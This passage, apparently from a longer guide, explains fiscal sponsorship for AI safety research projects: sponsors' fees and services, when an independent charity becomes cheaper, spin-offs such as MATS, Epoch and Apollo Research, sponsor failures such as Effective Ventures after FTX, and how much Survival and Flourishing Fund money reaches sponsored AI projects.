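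AE Studio, a software company, founded the AI Alignment Foundation to support approaches to AI alignment that other funders neglect. The foundation also lists several lines of research of its own. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, describes it as offering grants and fiscal sponsorship to independent researchers, educational programmes and engineers who build tools for examining how AI models work. A researcher could therefore get funding and sponsorship from the same place, which is convenient but leaves one organisation in control of both the grant and the job. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) advertised a separate eight-week fellowship at the foundation for six people in the autumn.

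The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative doesn't specialise in sponsorship, but it sponsors the AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT under Model A and considers other programmes that fit its mission, according to Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*.

Generalist sponsors are also available. The directory lists the Players Philanthropy Fund, which has more than 600 projects worldwide. In 2025 the fund was the receiving charity for AI Standards Lab and other AI projects. A generalist is likely to have well-tested procedures, but its staff may need the research explained to them before they can judge whether an unusual expense serves a charitable purpose.

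### Getting a place in late 2026

The main sponsors all appear open to new projects. Rethink Priorities was accepting expressions of interest in May 2026, and had advertised for another member of its Special Projects team a month earlier (*Special Projects Associate / Coordinator*). The directory, updated in March, lists Ashgro, SparkWell, the AI Alignment Foundation and a new sponsor, Beacon. Convergence invites applications but takes a limited number of programmes, and warns that refusals are often due to limited capacity.

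A sponsor with an open application form may still have no room for new projects. Sponsors often pause intake because they lack capacity, and a team of five can reach its limit quickly. Anyone who needs a sponsor by a particular date in 2027 should contact two or three of them now and ask when each could start.

Funding is often the bigger obstacle. Rethink Priorities asks for projects that have funding or expect to receive it. Anti Entropy wants confirmed funding, a funding round at an advanced stage, or evidence of concrete talks that are likely to succeed. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants the sponsorship agreement first, so a newcomer may be unable to get either a sponsor or a funder without already having the other.

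The sponsors' caution is understandable, because checking a project and drafting an agreement take staff time, and a sponsor that relies on fees earns nothing from a project that never raises money. Sponsors can reduce this risk by accepting a project conditionally. Manifund's *The AI Safety Research Fund* describes a proposed grantmaking charity that Anti Entropy had agreed to sponsor if the charity raised some initial funding. Its founders then appealed for donations on Manifund to meet that condition.

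If a funder insists on a signed agreement rather than a letter of acceptance, the researcher can ask the sponsor to sign the full agreement at once, with a clause that delays employment and all spending until the first grant arrives. The sponsor still has to do its checks without knowing whether it will be paid for them, so it is more likely to agree if the researcher can show that the funder has supported similar work before.

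## What sponsors charge and what the fee buys

Under Model A, nobody sends a project a bill for the sponsor fee. The sponsor collects it by moving part of the project's restricted fund into its own general fund. The Nonprofit Law Blog therefore describes the fee as an internal charge and points out that it is not income for the sponsor. (The sponsor has already recorded the grant as income.)

The blog also calls "service fee" a misleading name. A Model A sponsor, unlike a bookkeeping firm, becomes liable for its client's debts. Part of the fee pays for this risk, so a sponsor can reasonably charge more for a team with staff in five countries than for a single researcher.

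Under Model C, the sponsor keeps a share of each gift and grants the rest to the project. At a rate of 7%, the sponsor keeps $3,500 of a $50,000 gift and the project receives $46,500. Model C sponsors usually keep less because the project runs its own payroll and carries its own liability.

### A fee on income or a fee on spending

Most sponsors charge a percentage of the money a project receives. Of the 376 sponsors that Fiscal Sponsor Directory listed in May 2024, 96% did so, according to its *Directory facts*. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023), a survey of 100 sponsors by Social Impact Commons and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, found that only 5% charged a percentage of what the project spends.

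A fee on spending costs slightly less than a fee of the same percentage on income. On a $200,000 grant, 7% of income is $14,000, which leaves the project $186,000. If the fee is 7% of spending, the spending and the fee must total $200,000, so the project can spend $200,000 / 1.07 = $186,916 and the sponsor gets $13,084, or about 6.5% of the grant. In general, a rate of s on spending equals s / (1 + s) on income, so 14% of spending is about 12.3% of income.

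The timing of the fee can matter more than this difference. Suppose the three researchers with the $200,000 grant give up halfway through the year. A sponsor that charges 10% of income has already taken $20,000, and it may not have to refund any of it. A sponsor that charges 10% of spending has taken only about $9,000. But the sponsor does much of its work at the start, when it drafts the agreement and sets up payroll, so a fee on spending pays it after much of that work is done.

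A project that changes sponsors can also pay a fee on income twice on the same money. The Givinga Foundation, a sponsor in Boston, avoids this by charging nothing on money a project already holds, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Givinga Foundation*.

Neither kind of fee closely follows the sponsor's workload. A $100,000 annual cloud computing bill may require only 12 payments from the sponsor, but at 14% it adds $14,000 to the fee. A team with large computing costs and few staff therefore has a good case for a lower rate. Rethink Priorities and Ashgro both adjust their rates for complexity, so they may be open to this argument.

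### Prices in 2026

Rethink Priorities typically charges new projects 14% or more, depending on their needs, complexity and scale, but does not state whether this is a percentage of income or spending. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's income, while Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of the project's spending. BERI helps university groups for free, according to the EA Forum, but does not appear to publish a price for the independent projects it sponsors.

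General sponsors charge a similar range of fees. Tides Center, which hosts more than 130 social change projects, charges 9% of income. Educopia, which sponsors library and publishing projects, charges 15% under Model A and 10% under Model C for projects that join after June 2026. Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* starts at 8% under Model A and 6.5% under Model C, and falls for larger projects.

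| Sponsor | Rate | Date of price | Left from $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | 2026 | $172,000 if on income, $175,439 if on spending |
| Ashgro | 5% to 10% of income | Undated | $180,000 to $190,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | Undated | $186,916 |
| Tides Center | 9% of income | 2026 | $182,000 |
| Educopia, Model A | 15% of income | From June 2026 | $170,000 |
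| Educopia, Model C | 10% of income | From June 2026 | $180,000 |
| Social Good Fund, Model A | 8% of income | Undated | $184,000 |
| Social Good Fund, Model C | 6.5% of income | Undated | $187,000 |

If Rethink Priorities bases its fee on income, the three researchers would have $14,916 less to spend there than at Convergence. That amount is about a month of their budget.

In the field scan, sponsors that offered only Model A charged 8% to 12% of income, and those that offered only Model C charged 6% to 8%. Ashgro and Convergence are therefore cheap or about normal for Model A, and Rethink Priorities is expensive. Some guides give averages instead, such as the 12% for Model A and 7% for Model C in OpenGrants' *What is fiscal sponsorship and when do you need it?* That guide credits the field scan, but the scan reports only ranges. The figures come from a 2025 fact sheet that draws on the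 scan. Rates that range from 8% to 12% can't average 12%, so the fact sheet probably covers a different group of sponsors.

Rethink Priorities' higher price probably reflects its wider service. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of its Special Projects team, puts ordinary sponsorship at 6% to 10% of income, sometimes more, with operations support charged on top. The price also looks reasonable for the number of staff involved. The projects' direct costs averaged about $4.9 million a year from 2022 to 2025. At 14%, that would bring in about $690,000 a year, or $138,000 for each of the programme's five current staff, and this has to cover overheads as well as pay. (Earlier projects may have paid less.)

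Sponsors often charge more to host government money because it brings more paperwork and stricter audits. Tides charges 15%. Social Good Fund charges up to 20% on government grants, though it is not currently accepting new ones. An AI safety team that hopes for a government research grant should ask about the fee before it writes the budget.

The published rate also excludes the interest earned on project money. In the field scan, 68% of the sponsors that answered a question about this interest kept it for their general operations.

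### What the percentage includes and leaves out

Two sponsors can charge the same percentage for quite different services.

| Sponsor | Services it lists | Extra, or left to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Accounting, payroll, hiring rounds, visa applications, events | Writing grant applications |
| Ashgro | Accounting, legal and tax compliance, online access to balances | Not stated |
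| Convergence Analysis | Payments to staff, tax filings, bookkeeping, regular reports | Fundraising, recruitment, managing the team |
| Educopia | Accounting, payroll, annual audit review, two one-hour advice meetings a month | More consulting hours, large legal or accounting jobs |

Rethink Priorities offers hiring rounds, and its fee varies with a project's needs, so a team that wants three rounds may pay more than 14%. A team that has already hired everyone could ask for a price that excludes hiring rounds.

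None of the three AI safety sponsors mentions insurance or an independent audit in its list of services. They may well provide both, but a project should ask. In the field scan, 73% of sponsors had general liability insurance for their projects, excluding those that offered only Model C. Some sponsors are more specific. In *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*, Code for Society promises financial reports within 15 days of the end of each month, an annual audit by an outside accounting firm, and federal deposit insurance on balances of up to $5 million.

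Sponsors usually charge a project separately for costs that only that project causes. *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) tells projects to budget for anything beyond Superbloom's standard services, and Social Good Fund charges extra for additional insurance. A project also pays its own legal costs, and according to the Nonprofit Law Blog, the sponsor may charge for the time its staff spent on the problem. A single employment dispute could therefore cost a project more than several years of fees.

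The largest extra cost for an international team is likely to be the employer of record. At $625 a month per person, the rate assumed earlier for the team in four countries, employing the researchers in Brazil and Germany this way would cost $15,000 a year, more than Convergence's whole fee on the $200,000 grant. A sponsor that charged 7% of spending and passed this cost on would take $28,084 in total, about the same as the $28,000 taken by a sponsor that charged 14% of income and paid the employer of record itself. Rethink Priorities hires through an employer of record but does not state who pays for it, so the three researchers should ask before comparing its price with other sponsors' prices.

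### When a separate charity becomes cheaper

A sponsor's fee grows with a project's income, but many of the costs of running a separate charity stay roughly the same. A separate charity therefore becomes cheaper once the project's income is high enough. Let F be the charity's yearly administrative cost, f the sponsor's rate on income, and R the project's yearly income. The two options cost the same when fR = F, or R = F / f.

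If F is $40,000, the break-even income is $400,000 at a rate of 10% and about $286,000 at 14%. For a fee on spending, the formula is R = F(1 + s) / s, which gives about $611,000 at 7%.

The break-even income depends heavily on F, and published estimates differ widely. The Trust for Conservation Innovation's *Fiscal Sponsorship: A 360 Degree Perspective* (2014) estimates that an independent charity with an income of $1 million spends $305,000 a year on bookkeeping, payroll, legal work and other administration. A sponsor would charge it $90,000. At an income of $5 million, the administration and the fee would each cost $325,000. With F at $305,000, the break-even income would be about $3 million at a rate of 10% and $2.2 million at 14%.

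The trust was a sponsor, so it had an interest in making independence look expensive. It also estimated government fees for a new charity at $15,000, although the IRS now charges $600 for a full application and state fees are unlikely to make up the difference. Still, $305,000 is plausible for a charity with a professional back office. BERI's management and fundraising cost about $416,000 in 2024, when it spent $7.6 million.

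Pentacle's *When to Choose Fiscal Sponsorship Over 501(c)3 Incorporation* suggests that projects consider becoming independent at a much lower income, $250,000 a year, or after at least five years. If the sponsor charges 10%, a project with that income breaks even only if administering its own charity costs $25,000 a year. A commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization* goes further and recommends that US groups expecting $50,000 or less set up their own charity using the short application form. This saves money if a founder or volunteer keeps the books for free, because a 10% sponsorship fee on $50,000 would be $5,000 a year.

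Most of the disagreement is therefore about who does the work and whether anyone counts their time. A small charity can keep the cost down by buying part of a specialist's time. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* gives the example of the bookkeeping firm Jitasa, whose more than 300 employees serve over 1,500 nonprofits, or about five clients per employee. But somebody at the charity still has to answer the bookkeeper's questions, organise board meetings and renew the insurance.

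Suppose the $40,000 covers only outside help, and the project lead spends another 250 hours a year on administration that a sponsor would have handled. At $60 an hour, this time adds $15,000 to F.

The charity also has setup costs. The Trust for Conservation Innovation estimates that preparing and reviewing the application costs $20,000. Waiting for the IRS can cost more. The wait averages more than six months, according to Panorama Global's *Fiscal Sponsorship vs. 501(c)(3)*, and a founder who would have earned $80,000 a year loses $40,000 by going unpaid for six months. Spread over three years, for example, the $60,000 total adds $20,000 a year to F.

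| Costs included | F | Break-even at 10% | Break-even at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside help | $40,000 | $400,000 | $286,000 |
| And the project lead's time | $55,000 | $550,000 | $393,000 |
| And setup and delay | $75,000 | $750,000 | $536,000 |
| The 2014 estimate for a $1 million charity | $305,000 | $3,050,000 | $2,179,000 |

On these figures, a sponsor is cheaper for the three researchers, who would pay $28,000 even at 14% of income. A ten-person policy group with $1 million a year should compare real quotes, because a 14% fee would be $140,000, enough to employ a full-time operations manager and probably an accountant. The group could also have a sponsor hold its grants while it sets up its own charity, which would avoid most of the harm from the delay.

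The formula leaves out some burdens of both arrangements. The lead of a sponsored project also spends time on administration, such as waiting for approvals and sorting out receipts, so F should include only the hours beyond that. An independent charity bears its own legal risks, and its founders need a board willing to share the responsibility.

Tides tells applicants that a well-run independent nonprofit can expect to spend 20% to 30% of its income on administration and overheads. If that held for nonprofits of every size, a sponsor's 9% fee would always be lower, but the comparison overstates the savings from sponsorship because a sponsored project also pays for its own overheads, such as an office or an operations assistant.

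### Why small projects cost sponsors money

Whether a grant is $20,000 or $400,000, the sponsor has to approve the project, sign an agreement, put someone on payroll and report to the funder. If this work costs $10,000 a year, a 10% fee covers it only when the project's income reaches $100,000. On a $20,000 grant, the sponsor would collect $2,000 in fees and lose $8,000.

Ashgro takes projects of this size. At its current rates, it would have earned between $391 and $781 from the $7,810 grant for Cadenza Labs. Its average programme in 2023 spent less than $60,000, which suggests a fee of no more than about $6,000. Ashgro can probably afford this partly because it keeps its services simple and has larger projects. But Hepburn reported working full-time for Ashgro in 2024 and receiving no pay from it, so its fees may not have covered its real costs that year.

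About half of the sponsors that spent less than $10 million a year told Petkeviciute and colleagues that they did not recover their costs (the field scan gives the figure as 54% in one place and 48% in another). Most sponsors that covered their costs spent the equivalent of less than 10% of their projects' expenses on hosting them, while most of those that recovered few or none of their costs spent more than 20%. These figures come from only 39 sponsors, but they suggest that efficient hosting matters as much as the fee rate, since few sponsors could charge 20%.

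Some sponsors avoid small fees by refusing small projects. Convergence requires a project to spend at least $100,000 a year, so its minimum fee is about $7,000. Educopia requires an annual income of at least $150,000, so its minimum fee under Model A is $22,500.

Sponsors with a minimum fee let small projects in but take a larger share of their money. The Buckminster Fuller Institute has traditionally charged at least $7,000 to $10,000, or 10% for budgets over $100,000, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Buckminster Fuller Institute*. A $7,000 fee would take 35% of a researcher's $20,000 grant. Givinga offers a choice between 5% of income and a flat $2,500 a year plus 2.5%. The two options cost the same at an income of $100,000, and the plain 5% costs less below that.

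Large projects, by contrast, pay more than they cost to host under a single flat rate, and so subsidise the small ones. They can also most easily afford to leave, and when one does, the sponsor has less money to cover its losses on the others.

Tiered rates give large projects a reason to stay with a sponsor. Social Good Fund lowers its Model A rate by one percentage point for each $500,000 of income in a year, down to a minimum of 3%. If each rate applies only to the income within its band, a project with $1 million pays $40,000 on the first half and $35,000 on the second, or $75,000 in total. If F, the annual cost of running its own charity, is also $75,000, the project breaks even at that income. If F were $305,000, the project would need an income of about $7.7 million before its own charity became cheaper. Tides may also lower its fee after the first year for projects above $1 million.

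### Whether funders pay for administration twice

Some funders feel that a sponsor fee makes them pay for the same administration twice. They may already support the sponsor with a general grant, or the project's budget may include an operations manager as well as the fee. Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects for *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship* and report that funders resist paying a sponsor's costs when the sponsor calls them fees. These are grantees' views of funders, who might explain their reluctance differently.

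Sponsors can reply that an independent charity would also spend part of the grant on accountants, insurance and audits. The funder would pay for these either way, but a sponsor charges for them as one visible percentage. General grants to a sponsor need not duplicate its fee. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *As Fiscal Hosting Expands, What Philanthropy Should Know* argues that fees alone cannot pay for everything a sponsor does, and asks funders for multi-year core support as well.

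Suppose it costs a sponsor $30,000 to host the three researchers, and the fee brings in $20,000. A $10,000 general grant would pay for the work the fee didn't cover. If the grant were $30,000, funders would be paying for some of the work twice, unless the sponsor used the surplus to build a reserve or cut its fees.

Groups more often duplicate a sponsor's services by hiring an operations manager. A policy group wastes money if it pays Rethink Priorities to run its hiring rounds and also employs someone to run them. It should negotiate a lower rate or postpone the hire, unless it is preparing to become independent.

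A funder who suspects double payment can ask the sponsor what it costs to host its projects and how much it receives in fees, interest and general grants. Not every sponsor could answer, because only 54% of those in the field scan budgeted for and tracked the cost of hosting separately.

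## Leaving a sponsor, and losing one

The sponsor of a Model A project owns its grants, employs its staff and holds its contracts, so the project has to transfer all of these to leave. In a spin-off, it moves them to its own legal entity. MATS, the AI safety training programme, left BERI this way around the beginning of 2024.

### The steps of a spin-off

The founders first form a nonprofit corporation and appoint a board. They can do this without the sponsor's agreement, and it helps to start early. MATS's *Financial Transparency* links to a tax notice for 2023 that only very small charities file, so MATS's corporation existed before it received much money.

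The corporation then needs its own tax exemption. Until it has one, the sponsor has to supervise any money it gives the corporation. Sentient Futures began as AI for Animals, a project inside the charity Hive. Hive first ran it under Model A, then made grants to the new organisation while it worked towards its exemption, according to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*. A project that doesn't want to run a charity can avoid the application by moving to another sponsor.

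Funders may also have to consent, because their grant agreements are with the sponsor and may restrict where the money can go. When SPARC, a library coalition that supports open research, became independent, it immediately moved its membership dues and some grants to its new organisation. But some funders wanted a recipient that already had its tax exemption, so SPARC contracted with another charity, the Global Fairness Initiative, just to hold their money until the IRS approved the new organisation (SPARC, 2025).

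Next, the sponsor works out how much money is left after its fee, unpaid invoices and any holiday pay it owes. It may keep some back for late bills. The rest is still charitable money, so the sponsor can transfer it only for the purpose donors gave it for.

In the United States, staff usually have to leave their jobs with the sponsor and be hired by the new charity. The two organisations should agree on a date that leaves no gap in pay or health insurance. Cause IQ lists a director of the MATS programme among BERI's personnel, so even the programme's leadership needed a new employer. In the United Kingdom, existing employment contracts may transfer to the new organisation by law. A researcher hired through an employer of record can keep the same legal employer if the new charity signs its own agreement with that company.

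Visas can take longer. The new charity has to file its own petition for a researcher on an H-1B visa. If the sponsor was exempt from the annual cap and the new charity is not, the researcher may have to enter the H-1B selection for the first time and may not be selected. British work visas are also tied to the employer, and the new organisation needs a government licence to sponsor one.

The sponsor must also transfer or license the code and data it owns. Data about people needs particular care, because participants in an experiment may have agreed to let only the sponsor hold it. Everyday office systems are less sensitive but slow to separate. Sentient Futures had to move its files, passwords and databases out of Hive's accounts and reapply for charity discounts on software. Some discounts depend on being listed in the IRS's public register, and the IRS can take one or two months to add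 a new charity.

The whole process took Hive and Sentient Futures about nine months. Hive suggests that three to five months would often be enough, especially if the new organisation gets its exemption quickly. That looks optimistic for a project that has yet to file a full application, because the IRS alone can take more than six months. A spin-off also costs money. The Packard Foundation gave $60,200 to help Black Futures Lab complete its spin-off.

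Hive's main advice is to leave as soon as the project's aims clearly differ from the sponsor's, because shared systems become harder to separate as the project grows. This applies best to projects sponsored by charities like Hive, for which sponsorship was a sideline. A project at Ashgro, whose main business is sponsorship, has less reason to hurry.

### Why exit terms belong in the first contract

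The founders can recruit a board and apply to the IRS by themselves, but they need the sponsor's agreement to move the balance, code, data and supplier contracts, and to set a date for the staff to leave. A sponsor that is short of money has a reason to delay, because it may be earning fees and interest from the project.

Founders have the most bargaining power before they sign, when they can still choose another sponsor. After that, the sponsor owns the things they would want to take with them if they left. The Save the Manatee Club spent years in court over whether it could leave its sponsor.

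A good exit clause sets a notice period and a deadline for paying the balance to a charity that the project chooses. It limits how much the sponsor may withhold and for how long, and it specifies who gets the name, the website, the code and the data. It should also cover delays in the new charity's tax exemption.

The clause cannot remove the sponsor's discretion and control. The New Venture Fund's *Scholarly Publishing and Academic Resources Coalition Project Charter* (2024), the document under which it sponsored SPARC, sets out the timeframe and fees but reserves that discretion. A sponsor can promise to transfer the balance to another suitable charity for the same purpose, since that is a charitable use of the money, but it cannot promise to give the money to the founders.

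### What BERI paid MATS

MATS lists four payments from BERI in 2024: $1,000 on 29 January, $499,000 on 2 February, and $500,000 each on 10 May and 3 June. The first was probably a test of the bank details, in which case BERI paid $1.5 million in three equal instalments.

BERI's 2024 tax return, as republished by Siviq, lists $1,521,400 to MATS Research Inc as a "Sub Grant Award", so the payments were grants between charities rather than service fees or loan repayments. The two records differ by $21,400, possibly because BERI gave MATS equipment or paid a bill on MATS's behalf, but neither record includes an explanation.

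The money probably came from grants BERI had received for MATS. Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,641,368 to BERI for the programme before the spin-off. On 11 June 2024, eight days after BERI's last payment of the year, MATS received $3 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended to it directly. BERI's instalments seem to have supported the new charity until its main funder could pay it. They made up about a quarter of the cash donations MATS lists for 2024.

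MATS also separated from BERI more gradually than its description of itself as sponsored "prior to 2024" suggests. Only about half of what BERI spent on MATS in 2024 was grants. The other $1.6 million presumably paid to finish work that was already under way.

The purpose of the $450,000 that MATS received from BERI on 5 March 2025 is less certain, because the payment falls outside the 2024 return. BERI still held restricted money at the end of 2024, so this was most likely the rest of the project's balance, which BERI could release once it had settled the bills. But a new gift from a donor through BERI would look the same on MATS's list.

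### Epoch and Apollo Research

The tax records of Epoch's departure from Rethink Priorities look puzzling. Grantable lists a $3.1 million grant from Rethink Priorities to Epoch's new charity in 2024, but the charity's first return, summarised in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows only $80,010 in contributions that year.

Rethink Priorities records a grant when it commits the money, while Epoch records it when the money arrives. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) lists $3,103,764 in unpaid grants at the end of 2024, so Epoch almost certainly received that money in 2025. Rethink Priorities also still held $1,364,883 for Epoch's work, so it had yet to transfer about $4.5 million when the new charity finished its first year.

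Epoch AI's *our funding* describes the group as an independent nonprofit but gives no reason for the move. The group's size would be reason enough, since a 10% sponsor fee on the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave it in October 2026 would have been about $2.3 million.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its research and model testing to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). It also wanted to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and it had raised money from investors, who cannot buy shares in a charity.

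A charity may not give its property to a company with private shareholders, so Apollo, unlike MATS and Epoch, could not receive its assets as a grant. An outside firm valued the intellectual property Apollo wanted to take, and the new company bought it at that price. Rethink Priorities held $1.9 million for Apollo at the end of 2024. Apollo said any remaining nonprofit money should go towards the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting other work on AI evaluations, but it had not settled the details.

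Donors could still object that their gifts built a team and a reputation from which investors may now profit. The sale compensated the nonprofit for its intellectual property, but staff and reputation are harder to price. Apollo replies that it had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company. It has also reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations.

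### How one project's debts can reach the others

Under Model A, a sponsor and all its projects are one legal entity, so anyone who sues over one project's conduct sues the charity that holds everyone's money. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held $6.6 million for eight sponsored projects and $3.8 million in restricted money for its own programmes.

Suppose a sponsor has $300,000 of its own, a $1 million insurance policy and $4 million in restricted funds for ten projects. An employee of one project wins $2 million in court. If the policy covers the claim, the insurer pays $1 million and the sponsor pays $300,000, which leaves $700,000 unpaid. The employee may then seek the rest from the restricted fund of the project that caused the harm and, if that fund is too small, try to collect from the funds of the other nine.

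The sponsor would reply that it may use those funds only for the purposes donors specified. It might have to freeze the nine projects' spending until the court decided, so they could miss payroll even if they kept all their grants. Even if the court agreed with the sponsor, the projects' employer would have no money of its own.

A sponsor can reduce this risk by refusing dangerous projects or by putting such a project in a company it owns (Model L). Model C avoids most of the risk, although the grantee's next payment still depends on the sponsor's survival.

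### Effective Ventures after FTX

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American. They hosted several organisations, including Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Effective Ventures had also received large gifts connected with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022 after its founder misused customers' money.

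The administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover gifts it made before it failed. The claim by FTX's administrators was against the Effective Ventures charities rather than individual projects, so it also threatened projects that had received nothing from FTX. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022.

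A year later, Effective Ventures announced that it would pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. It also planned to separate its projects into independent organisations. Giving What We Can completed its move on 31 August 2024, with new charities in both countries, and said it could now match its governance more closely to its mission.

80,000 Hours has also left. In *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards*, it announced two new entities and said that the change would not significantly affect its programmes. Both organisations continued after leaving the sponsor, but they had to build new boards and administrations while the sponsor was dealing with the consequences of FTX's collapse.

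### Two sponsors that stopped

Rethink Charity, which is separate from Rethink Priorities, closed its sponsorship programme in 2022, but the charity itself stayed open. It said that other sponsors now offered services as good or better at a similar cost, and that its staff were helping projects with their next steps. It did not publish where each project or its balance went. The charity gave up some income by closing the programme, since the fees had helped to stabilise its own funding.

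It named Rethink Priorities, the Players Philanthropy Fund and the operations arm of Effective Ventures as alternatives. A project that chose Effective Ventures would soon have faced the FTX claims and then had to move again.

Open Collective Foundation, which hosted more than 600 groups through an online platform, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve because its model was not financially sustainable. It stopped accepting donations about two weeks later, gave the groups until the end of September to spend or transfer their money, and planned to dissolve at the end of the year. A group with $10,000 and no paid staff could probably spend the money in time, but one with employees and a two-year grant needed another legal entity to employ its staff and hold the grant.

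Open Collective Foundation's prices may help explain the problem. Its *Fiscal Sponsorship made easy*, written several years before the closure, listed a fee of 5% on crowdfunded donations and 4% to 8% on other gifts. A group that raised $10,000 by crowdfunding would have paid $500 for accounting, tax filings and payments.

Even an orderly closure is hard on a small team. The Xylom, a small newsroom, has had to change sponsors more than once. Its editor, Ip, wrote in *An Update Regarding Our Fiscal Sponsor* that the priority was to keep an employee in work while the newsroom could still receive incoming grants.

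### Protections for a project

No single protection would have worked against all three sponsors' problems.

| Protection | Effective Ventures | Rethink Charity | Open Collective Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Money for lawyers and part of the settlement | Little effect, since it chose to stop | More time for groups to move |
| Insurance | Possibly some legal costs, but probably not the returned gifts | No effect | No effect |
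| Audit | Unlikely to reveal a donor's fraud | No effect | Possibly an early sign that fees were too low |
| Separate bank account | Little effect, since the charity still owned the money | Easier to calculate the final balance | Easier to calculate the final balance |
| Separate legal entity | Some protection from claims over other projects' gifts | Staff keep their employer | Staff keep their employer |
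| Exit clause | A quicker departure with undisputed money | A guaranteed notice period | A longer notice period, if the sponsor could afford it |

Separate accounts and audits are more useful against a sponsor that spends restricted money on itself, as the San Francisco Parks Alliance did. A separate account makes a missing balance easier to notice if the project lead can see the statements. Audits arrive late; for example, the auditor signed Rethink Priorities' 2024 accounts in August 2025, finding that they presented its finances fairly.

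A sponsor can also have less in reserve than its policy suggests. Rethink Priorities aims to keep at least six months of budgeted expenses in its main account. Its $18.4 million in cash at the end of 2024 was well above that target, but much of it belonged to restricted funds or was already promised to others. Its unrestricted net assets were $4.7 million, less than three months of spending at that year's rate, though up from under $1 million a year earlier.

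The cash also exceeded the federal deposit insurance limit by about $17.7 million. The limit is $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so opening more accounts at the same bank would not normally increase coverage. Spreading the money across several banks would reduce the uninsured amount, as would holding some of it in short-term government debt.

The amount a sponsor spends on insurance is a poor guide to its coverage. Rethink Priorities spent $64,137 in 2024 and BERI spent $13,959, but they do different work and may have bought different coverage. A project should ask for the policy limits, whether all projects share them, and whether the policy covers employment claims and work abroad.

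A project can also limit its losses by leaving less money with the sponsor. If a funder pays a $500,000 grant in quarterly instalments, the sponsor never needs to hold much more than $125,000 of it at once. The team then has to keep enough in reserve to survive a late instalment, and the funder has to agree to send later payments elsewhere if the sponsor fails.

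## Whether sponsorship makes unaffiliated and remote research feasible

A team that joins a Model A sponsor gives up legal control of its project and shares some of the risks of the sponsor's other projects. In return, it hopes to do research that it could not otherwise do. That hope rests on five premises:

1. Some of the money for AI safety can reach only charities.
2. A sponsor is quicker or cheaper than a new charity.
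3. A sponsor will accept the project.
4. The sponsor can pay people where they live.
5. Administration was what held the team back.

Researchers do not need a sponsor if a funder would pay them directly or their own charity would serve them just as well. Sponsorship will not solve their problem if no sponsor accepts them, the sponsor cannot pay them, or they mainly need something other than a sponsor.

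### How much money goes through sponsors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder, listed 88 recommendations in 2025 and named the receiving charity for each. Readers can use this list to estimate how much of the fund's money reaches AI projects through a charity run by another organization.

An award counts here if the project works on AI and the money goes to a separate charity that appears to host it. This excludes universities and a charity's own teams, such as Rethink Priorities' AI Strategy team. It also excludes Founders Pledge, which helps donors give to other charities and received an award for a London think tank, and BERI's collaboration with a research centre at Berkeley, because those researchers already have a university.

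| Receiving charity | Awards | Amount | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Foundation | 2 | $1,784,000 | AI Policy Institute, Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Ashgro | 8 | $1,609,500 | Medronho, AI Safety Camp, half of the Eisenstat Research Program and five others |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 4 | $1,197,000 | AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, research by John Wentworth and by David Lorell |
| BERI | 2 | $1,088,000 | Oxford China Policy Lab, ILINA Program |
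| Rethink Priorities | 2 | $897,000 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for AI Security and Access |
| Epistea | 3 | $864,000 | ACS Research, Live Theory, Amplifying AI Safety |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | $491,000 | AI Standards Lab, Compassion in Machine Learning, EthicsNet |
| Impact Academy | 1 | $336,000 | Singapore AI Safety Hub |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Shared with Ashgro | $296,500 | The other half of the Eisenstat Research Program |
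| Whistleblower Netzwerk | 1 | $251,000 | OAISIS |
| Good Forever Foundation | 1 | $202,000 | Research by James Payor |
| Convergence Analysis | 1 | $66,000 | Modeling Cooperation |
| Total | 28 | $9,082,000 | |

Sponsored AI projects received 32% of the recommendations and 26% of the round's $34.33 million. Their share of the AI money alone would be somewhat higher, because the round also funded work in areas such as biosecurity and longevity. The median award was about $240,000, and seven were below $100,000. Ashgro, BERI and Rethink Priorities together account for 40% of the sponsored money.

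Some of these classifications are uncertain. The fund did not describe the projects, so Missing Measures is counted as an AI project on little evidence, and Medronho is counted because Ashgro accepts only AI safety work. Impact Academy may have started the Singapore hub itself. No single doubtful case would change the total by more than $600,000. The AI Policy Institute has a larger effect, since its $1,635,000 is 18% of the total.

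About $1.25 million of the money was also conditional on the projects raising donations from other people. The fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants.

The count does not show how many researchers need a sponsor. The fund refuses individuals without one, so everyone in the table had already found a charity to sponsor them. The table omits researchers who looked for a sponsor and failed, and those who took a job instead. The people running some of the 28 projects might have preferred to receive the money directly if the fund had allowed it. The count also does not show where the staff live or whether they work for the sponsor.

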